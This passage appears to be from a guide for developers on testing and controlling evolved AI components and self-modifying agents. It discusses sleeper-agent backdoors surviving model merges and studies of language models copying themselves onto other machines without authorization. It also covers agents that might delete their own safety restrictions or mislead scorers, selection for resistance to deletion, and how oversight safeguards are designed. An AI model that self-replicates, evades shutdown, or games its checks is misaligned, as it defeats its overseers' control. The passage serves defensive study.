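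Later analysis explained much of the circuit, but not how it measures the length of a pulse. The unconnected cells lie beside, or on, the paths of signals whose timing is critical, so they probably adjust small delays. Partial understanding can be enough if it answers the question that matters for safe use. The main worry about using this kind of circuit was that an error could build up slowly over hours and then cause a sudden failure. The analysis ruled this out by finding that all of the circuit's feedback loops return to a fixed state during every high half of the input wave.

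An agent program can depend on the version of the language model, the tools it calls, the speed of the server, and the format of the files it receives, just as an evolved circuit can depend on its chip and the room temperature. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, and scoring each circuit on all of them. The same approach works for software, so a component that has to run with several models should be scored with several during the search.

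### Are evolved networks harder to read?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent and found the evolved ones less tangled. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, makes evolved designs look very tangled.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by its own CPPN. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT created the next set. Visitors had no assigned target and could choose whatever looked interesting.

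One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that drew it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, by gradient descent until it drew the same skull. A CPPN's input is only a position, so they could draw the activity of every neuron as a picture and see how each network built up its output.

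Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved network and persisted. Separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's patterns were irregular through all 12 layers, and symmetry appeared only in the final image. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink while the rest still looked like a skull, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

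Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one rule, such as the symmetry of the two sides. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. They compare it to code where a programmer has copied the same function into many files and altered each copy slightly.

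They suspect that large language models have the same fault, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. That would make sense if it had separate machinery for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, perhaps because the machinery had become unified or only because training had covered more cases.

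The skull comparison is limited because the networks are tiny, each draws a single picture, and the paper examines only three pictures in depth. The researchers also chose which weight changes to display, although they published all of them and report that the displayed ones are typical. They checked that the trained network's disorder wasn't just a result of looking at neurons individually, by examining combinations of neurons and random changes to many weights at once.

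Picbreeder had no fixed score, which is the most important limit for a developer. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution toward a fixed target to produce fractured networks too. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT evolved networks to reproduce particular Picbreeder images. Those networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, a possible sign of the same fracturing. People on Picbreeder often settled on a simple regularity such as symmetry long before a recognizable object appeared, and later pictures inherited it. A search that selects only for a benchmark score does not favor such regularities for their own sake.

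Lehman and Stanley tested whether the cleaner structure has practical value. They repeatedly trained networks on a small part of a picture, first toward a changed version, such as a skull with an open mouth, and then back to the original. After each cycle, they checked whether the rest of the picture had degraded. Over 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks damaged it less than the trained ones did on all four changes that suited their structure. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, every network damaged it badly.

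In a control that bears directly on structure, they added spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks, connected so weakly at first that the pictures looked the same. The more spare neurons a network had, the more it forgot, apparently because training used them to patch the small region it was working on. Most of the changes to the pictures came from the Picbreeder networks themselves, which could have favored those networks, but their advantage also held for two changes that an image-editing model designed.

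Another follow-up suggests that clean structure doesn't require evolution. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to do a task and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network was also trained to keep its activity easy to reconstruct, which favors regular patterns. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons. On modular division, a transformer trained with this method and weight decay, which keeps weights small, generalized to unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as one trained with weight decay alone. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three papers, so the idea still needs independent tests.

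Some researchers doubt that ordinary trained networks are so disorganized. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's activity. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the work important but some of the reaction overblown, and warns against comparing the 90 percent directly with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent.

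Cammarata's estimate and the skull comparison don't flatly contradict each other. A neuron with one clear job is evidence against entanglement but weaker evidence against fracture, because ten neurons could each have the clear job of counting a different kind of object.

A developer who breeds a network by its score has no good reason to expect it to be easier to interpret than a trained one. It may be harder if the method makes small changes to all the weights, as evolution strategies do. Agent programs are easier to inspect because they are text, whether or not they were evolved.

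### Removing parts and looking inside

Removing a part and running the component again tests what that part contributes, and this works on networks, circuits and programs. If a research subagent is just as accurate without its fact-checking step, that step isn't responsible for its accuracy, even if it looks sensible.

The method can miss parts that back each other up. If two steps catch the same error, removing either one changes nothing, so a developer might conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal this, but 32 parts form 496 pairs. The method can also miss small effects. When Thompson's program held certain cells in one corner constant, each change lowered the score too little to notice, but together they clearly lowered it. Thompson had to finish the tests by hand, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

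A developer with access to a network's weights can also look for the information the network uses. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The developer records the network's activity on inputs that involve a concept and on inputs that don't, and takes the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction in the network's activity, along which the developer can measure new inputs. In the evolved networks that ignored the look of food and poison because the two always alternated, a probe might find a direction that tracks whether the previous object was food or poison. If removing that direction ruined the network's choices, the developer would have good evidence that the network relied on the alternation. Without the removal, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

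More ambitious methods try to map everything a language model represents. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, this approach had disappointed by 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to text with no religious content. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

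Some researchers have since chosen narrower goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes judging methods by whether they help with measurable tasks on current models. One influence on this approach was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being evaluated. A component that recognizes tests can behave differently in them, which would undermine any test record. The 3/n bound would then cover only the component's behavior under test.

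Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The company reports that these descriptions make unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. A description can still be wrong, so a developer should check it against how the component behaves.

For an evolved component, such tools are most useful for comparing it with the starting design. A developer can run both on the same inputs and look for differences in their internal activity, especially where they give the same answer. A new internal signal about the scorer or the test format would be a reason to investigate. The tools require access to the model's internals, and they can miss things, so finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety.

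### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves mathematically that a component has a stated property for every input in a given range, including untested ones. The two-neuron network for |x|, which adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the developer wants to prove that its output never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1.

A quick method works out the range of each neuron separately. Each stays between 0 and 1, so their sum stays between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 at once, which can't happen. Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. When x is positive or zero, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. When x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. This proves that the output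 never exceeds 1 for any x in the range, which no finite number of tests could do.

The same method also detects a broken network. The faulty child from the earlier crossover example, with two copies of the first neuron, computes 2 × max(0, x). Its output reaches 2 at x = 1, so the proof fails and that input is a counterexample.

Larger networks have many more cases to check. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so 50 of them have up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Verification programs rule out most combinations early and use loose ranges where they can, but complete proofs remain practical mainly for small networks and simple numerical properties, such as a controller's maximum output or the stability of a small classifier.

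For a language model, stating the property to be proved is often harder than proving it. For example, nobody has a formula that separates harmful advice from harmless advice. Proving properties of the code around the model is more promising. A developer may be able to prove that, whatever text the model produces, a subagent can write to only one folder or can't send a payment without a valid approval.

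A proof also covers only what its mathematical description of the component includes. A proof based on the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit would have left out the unconnected cells, the temperature and the differences between chips, all of which affected what the circuit did.

### Evolving readable code from the start

Another option is to evolve code instead of a network wherever code can do the job. In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) evolved code to control a simulated swimmer with two joints. The swimmer has to reach a target in the turbulent water behind four cylinders, and the controller can set only the angular acceleration of each joint.

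The search began with a simple program that made the swimmer undulate but ignored the target. Language-model agents with access to a small library of physical knowledge read the results of earlier simulations and rewrote the program. A fixed simulator scored each version. After 19 rounds, the best controller in a representative run was 244 lines of code. It used no neural network and ran without the agents that wrote it.

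Sun and colleagues then froze five controllers, one from each run, and tested them in 12 new situations. They moved the target, rearranged or removed cylinders, and changed the speed of the water. The best-studied controller reached the target in all 12, and the five together succeeded in 52 of 60 attempts. Five neural networks trained by reinforcement learning had all reached the original target, but none reached it in any of the new situations.

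Readable code may only partly explain this striking contrast. The networks had learned in one situation, without the library of physical knowledge, and might have done much better if trained in varied water. Twelve successes are also a small sample. If the 12 situations had been drawn at random from everything the swimmer might face, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the failure rate would be 22 percent. Sun and colleagues picked them deliberately, so even that bound doesn't strictly apply.

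Readable code did make it easier to find out how the controller worked. One part of the code steers toward the target, another concentrates the turn in the more favorable half of each body stroke, and a third adds a short burst when a large turn is incomplete. Sun and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, and the effects matched the roles that the code suggested. For each removal, they released the swimmer at three different moments in the flow. Without steering, it never reached the target. Without the half-stroke adjustment, it arrived about 13 time units late on a journey that normally takes about 34. Without the burst, it was 3.6 units late.

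Evolved code can become harder to read. By round 19, this controller had 7.3 times as many non-comment lines as the starting program and 4.2 times as many adjustable numbers. A developer can limit program length or reward shorter programs of equal quality. Ignoring comments on a first reading also helps, because language models have written comments that misdescribed evolved code.

Readable code has another limit in agent programs. A line such as `answer = ask(question)` is clear, but nearly all of the behavior lies in the model it calls. The code shows only what the model receives and what happens to its answer, so the developer still has to test the model itself.

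### Why checking the parts isn't enough

A system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. Shao and colleagues tested an evolved coding workflow that kept the same underlying model, but combining three attempts removed most of its refusals of harmful requests. A safety test of the model alone could not have revealed this.

Suppose three subagents in a chain each pass 3,000 fresh tests, and the chain fails only when one of them does. Each subagent's failure rate has an upper bound of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Adding the three bounds gives 0.3 percent for the chain, but confidence in that total could be as low as 85 percent, because each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Restoring 95 percent confidence raises the total to 0.41 percent. The calculation also assumes that each subagent receives inputs like those in its tests, whereas the second subagent actually receives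 whatever the first one produces, including its odd mistakes. If the whole chain passes 3,000 fresh tests, its bound is 0.1 percent without either assumption about the subagents.

Merged models are harder to check because their parts no longer exist separately. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how unsafe behavior persists as AI systems change, and lists model merging as one way such behavior can pass from one model to another. It also cites work on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. This behavior can survive later safety training.

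A merged child could inherit such behavior from just one parent. In the earlier example with three parents, TIES kept one parent's large change at full size, while a plain average cut it to a third. TIES does this whether the change supports arithmetic or a response to a hidden trigger, so a method that protects rare skills from dilution can also preserve rare faults. Evolving the merge recipe doesn't prevent this unless candidates are scored on inputs that reveal the fault.

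Merging could also weaken safe behavior. Safety training changes a model's weights. If only one of three parents has had it, a plain average keeps a third of that change, which may not be enough to keep the model refusing harmful requests. A merge can also combine one parent's knowledge of a dangerous subject with another parent's willingness to answer, so the child can be dangerous even if every parent has a good safety record.

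A child trained on its parents' outputs can still inherit an unwanted trait, even if no weights are merged. Gong and colleagues cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through generated data that doesn't openly express it. Reading or filtering the data may therefore miss the trait.

One recommendation is to record each model's ancestry and test every descendant independently. A fault that appears in several descendants may not be inherited, since it could have another cause, such as later training on the same data. A developer who suspects one parent can repeat the merge without it and run the same tests on both children. Researchers have proposed defenses such as SafeMERGE, but it is not yet known whether any protection lasts through a long series of varied updates.

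### A procedure for checking the winner

The table lists the checks in a practical order. The early checks test for faults that the developer can still repair, and the last one measures the finished system.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the component and record its ancestry, model version, tools and settings | Exactly what the later results apply to | Anything about its behavior |
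| 2. Read the code, prompts or merge recipe beside the starting design | Instructions and loopholes that shouldn't be there | What a network or language model does inside |
| 3. Vary the inputs and conditions one at a time, such as order, length, wording and model version | Which of these the component depends on | Dependence on anything the developer didn't vary |
| 4. Remove parts, singly and in groups | Which parts the behavior needs under the tested conditions | The role of parts that back each other up, unless removed together |
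| 5. Examine internal activity, if the weights are available | Evidence for or against a suspected rule | That no other rule is at work |
| 6. Prove narrow properties of small networks or the surrounding code | That a stated property holds for every input in a stated range | Properties nobody can define, or effects missing from the mathematical description |
| 7. Install the component in the full system and try realistic and hostile inputs | Failures caused by the way parts interact | That no other hostile input would work |
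| 8. Run fresh tests once on the unchanged full system | An upper limit on the failure rate, about 3/n if nothing fails | The failure rate on inputs unlike the tests |

Any repair changes the system, so the developer should repeat the checks that the repair could affect and draw new questions for the final tests. The number of final tests depends on how many failures the job can tolerate. For a subagent that drafts summaries for a person to read, 300 tests without a failure and a 1 percent limit on the failure rate may be enough. For one that can issue refunds, even 3,000 tests without a failure would be consistent with one bad decision in 1,000, so a provable limit on the size of each refund may be more useful than another 10,000 tests.

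## Controlling who selects and copies evolved components

Test results for a finished component apply only while it stays unchanged, and an agent program may be able to change itself. An agent that could rewrite its own code and start new copies of itself might keep evolving after the developer's search ended, toward goals no one chose.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes two settings in which AI systems could evolve. In a breeder setting, people define fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, nobody defines fitness, and a variant becomes common because it lasts longer or makes more copies. GRAFT and AgentBreeder are breeder settings, because people chose the benchmarks and a fixed program selected which candidates had offspring.

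The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a small digital ecosystem that biologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites that skipped part of the work of copying and took what they needed from their neighbors. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by parasites of the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. Ray had not specified any of these behaviors, and the programs were far too simple to plan them.

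An ecosystem is also hard to shut down. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that any imperfect control on reproduction selects for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the invented example below, a security team repeatedly tries to delete a self-copying agent. Each sweep removes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a resistant variant, which starts as one copy in 1,000. Between sweeps, both kinds multiply by the same factor.

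| Sweep | Resistant share beforehand | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 50.4% |

The first sweep removes 99 percent of the copies, but by the fourth the same method removes only half, because the survivors can multiply. If only the developer could make copies, the 1 percent left after the first sweep would stay at 1 percent.

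### Does breeding for intelligence weaken the breeder?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider a breeder setting less likely to end in catastrophe, but they don't think it is safe. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect people's control over the animals' reproduction. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, and human control depends on people having more of this ability than the systems do. Each successful generation could therefore slightly weaken the breeder's control.

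The opposing argument began as a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition would favor selfish AI systems. Hendrycks relied on three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit the differences. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets all three conditions but has often produced meek, obedient animals, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The three conditions predict selfishness only if selection is also blind. As long as people control reproduction, the usual test of domestication, the result depends on what they want.

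Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry also challenges the link between ability and control. He points out that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and programs that easily beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. Greater ability therefore doesn't always weaken control. But skill at chess is useless for getting around a restriction, whereas an agent bred to find faults in software may also get better at finding faults in the software that confines it. The dog example is limited too, because breeders selected dogs for temperament, while most searches for better agents score only ability. AgentBreeder's ability-only runs raised safety in two cases and lowered it in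 one.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for obedience, a platform may later select for engagement, and an attacker for the ability to evade filters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan, and argues that the resulting harms would still come from human aims, as the harms of addictive cigarettes do. The distinction matters mainly for prevention, because laws can deter people who breed harmful agents but can't deter blind selection.

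### How close is the danger?

Boudry published a shorter version of the argument as a comment in PNAS, saying that the April paper overstated how close AI was to a dangerous form of evolution. One dispute is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment.

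Boudry expects some self-copying agents to escape eventually, by accident or through malice, and thinks the likely result is a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that when expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome in that range. They also argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior and so can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. Statistics support this last point, since even a long run of clean tests can't rule out a rare failure.

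Their most concrete evidence comes from two studies of AI systems copying themselves. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions to do so. In the other, language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without authorization. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but the abilities remove one obstacle to an ecosystem. Upkeep is another obstacle. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper noted that people still provided what AI systems need to keep running.

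Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genes, so judging by behavior is nothing new. That is true but only partly reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that bred potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Müller and colleagues worry about this kind of hidden fault. Boudry also objects that restricting a technology as a precaution means losing its benefits.

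A developer can create the conditions for deception to evolve without letting anything escape. In some evolutionary searches, a candidate that misleads the scorer gets more offspring, which can inherit the trick. Boudry also argues that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's deception doesn't help it reproduce, but that reasoning doesn't apply to these searches.

Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

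### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether selection for ability weakens control by evolving the same starting agent in many separate runs, choosing parents by ability in half of them and at random in the rest. Every few generations, they would check whether the agents still obeyed a stop command and stayed within their permissions, without using the results for selection. If compliance declined only in the runs that selected for ability, that would support Müller and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with different skills would show whether breeding for computer security is riskier than breeding for a skill like chess.

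Researchers can also measure how close self-copying agents are to forming an ecosystem. Their population grows only if each copy leaves, on average, more than one working copy before it stops. Suppose each copy makes three attempts to spread. If 20 percent succeed, the average is 0.6 and the population dies out. If 40 percent succeed, the average is 1.2, and after 20 generations there are about 38 times as many copies. Researchers could estimate this average on an isolated network where agents have to find their own computing power and defenders try to remove them. One successful copy in a laboratory shows only that the average is above zero, which isn't enough for the population to grow.

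For models with public weights, the useful evidence would be a record of which versions people copy and modify. If traits that almost no users want keep spreading, the comparison to ecology becomes stronger. If versions diverge according to their users' tastes, Boudry's description of many breeders fits better.

Measurements can narrow the range of plausible risks, but deciding how much benefit to give up for a lower risk of disaster is a value judgment.

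### Turning the distinction into thresholds

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the two settings useful but too vague for regulators. They propose assessing five properties of the whole system around a model. The table applies each property to a supervised breeding search.

| Property | In a supervised search | When to tighten control |
|---|---|---|
| Making copies | The search program starts each candidate and stops it after its test | A candidate can start copies that outlast the test |
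| Inheritance | Offspring keep code, prompts or weights | Copies keep changes that nobody recorded |
| Variation | The search makes changes between tests | The agent changes itself while in use |
| Selection | The developer's fitness test decides | Engagement, income or escaping removal decides |
| Access to the outside world | An isolated test environment | A browser, cloud account or payment system |

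Every evolutionary search has inheritance, variation and selection, so a rule that counted these properties would flag a harmless search for better prompts. Copying and outside access are better warning signs.

Rana and Singh also list conditions for release. An agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It should run in isolation, with an independent log of its high-risk tool calls, and pass shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance. Each variant should carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke. A signature is a code calculated from a file and a secret key, and it stops matching if the file changes. A server that runs only signed components will therefore reject an agent that has rewritten itself since its approval.

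Most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules, which are easy to audit. The shutdown tests also need a numerical standard, which Rana and Singh don't give. A developer could choose a tolerable share of ignored commands and use the 3/n bound to calculate how many tests are needed.

### What to hold fixed while components evolve

A developer can let an agent rewrite nearly all of its own program and still keep control of the search. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, from September 2026, Qiankai Xu had one agent solve a batch of tasks, read the records of its attempts, and then edit the program that ran it. The agent could change or delete any of the program's original 49 lines and add new ones.

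Xu warns that the agent in this arrangement could delete safety restrictions from its program or get answers without doing the tasks. The safeguards therefore sit outside the part the agent can edit.

- **The model and the interface.** The model's weights stay frozen. A fixed interface calls the model, carries out its commands and records the whole run, so an edit can't switch off the recording.
- **The scorer.** An automatic check rejects any update that touches files outside the agent's program. In evaluations, the correct answers and grading tests enter the environment only after the agent has finished.
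- **The surroundings.** Each run takes place in an isolated environment. While editing its program, the agent can reach only a few websites, such as those that distribute software packages.
- **The size of each update.** The agent may add at most 500 lines in the first round and 100 in the fifth. Xu introduced this limit after early versions filled up with rules that suited only single tasks.
- **Review.** A script scans the evaluation records for signs of cheating, and other agents examine whatever it flags. Xu also recommends reviewing the evolved code before use.

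The reviewers confirmed no cheating in the reported evaluations. Xu didn't run the same search without the safeguards, so it isn't clear how much cheating they prevented. Access to software packages also leaves a small gap in the safeguards, because a package can contain code from almost anyone. A developer could close this gap by supplying approved copies of the packages.

These safeguards limit what a bad edit can affect, but they don't stop the agent from making one. Xu's system accepted any update that ran and stayed within the rules, without checking whether it improved the score. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, added a feature that deleted old parts of a conversation, sometimes including the user's requests. Its tasks then took longer. Luna mistook the delay for pointless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the conversation it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its final program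 scored 9.2 points below the original. A validation test before each update could have caught this.

Copying needs a fixed rule too. The simplest rule lets an agent propose a new version but not deploy it. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, starts only approved versions and limits how many run at once. Subagents can still start and stop freely within a task, as long as none of their changes persist after the task without approval.

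### What a record of ancestry adds

A record of ancestry shows which versions each component came from and what changed at each step. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose treating model variants as genetic material, and Rana and Singh list what to track on this view: system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. For an evolved component, it makes sense to also record the scorer's version, the test results and where copies are running.

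Xu's experiment shows how such a record helps. After two more rounds of evolution on a new set of tasks, the program of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 47 to 38 points on GAIA2, one of the benchmarks it had evolved on earlier. Xu traced the drop to a single rule, added in the last update, that made one category of task impossible. Each round had included 20 old tasks to guard against such losses, but the last batch contained none from that category. The 20 tasks were spread evenly over five benchmarks, so only four came from GAIA2. If a category makes up a fifth of a benchmark, a random draw of four tasks misses it 41 percent of the time.

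With every version saved, a developer can remove the faulty rule and keep the other improvements. In a longer lineage, if version 64 has a fault that version 0 lacked, the developer tests version 32, then keeps halving the range that contains the change, and finds the responsible edit in six tests. This works if the fault persisted once it appeared and the test detects it reliably. With crossover, each child has two or more parents, so the developer instead tests the parents, then the parents of any that have the fault, and so on. If no parent has the fault, it arose when the search made the child.

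A developer can also use the record to trace a problem from its source to everything it affected. If an adapter turns out to be dangerous, the developer can find every merged model that contains it and every server running one of those models. If the scorer turns out to be faulty, the developer can find which candidates were selected because of the faulty version's scores. Without the record, the developer may have to guess what to withdraw or withdraw everything.

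Each part of an agent needs its own recorded history, because a family tree of whole agents doesn't show where the parts came from. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI lineages become tangled as developers borrow improvements from one another. One agent may take a tool from a second and a paragraph of instructions from a third. The agents must not be able to edit this record. Copies made outside the system won't appear in it, so the developer also has to compare the record with what is running and stop anything that isn't listed.
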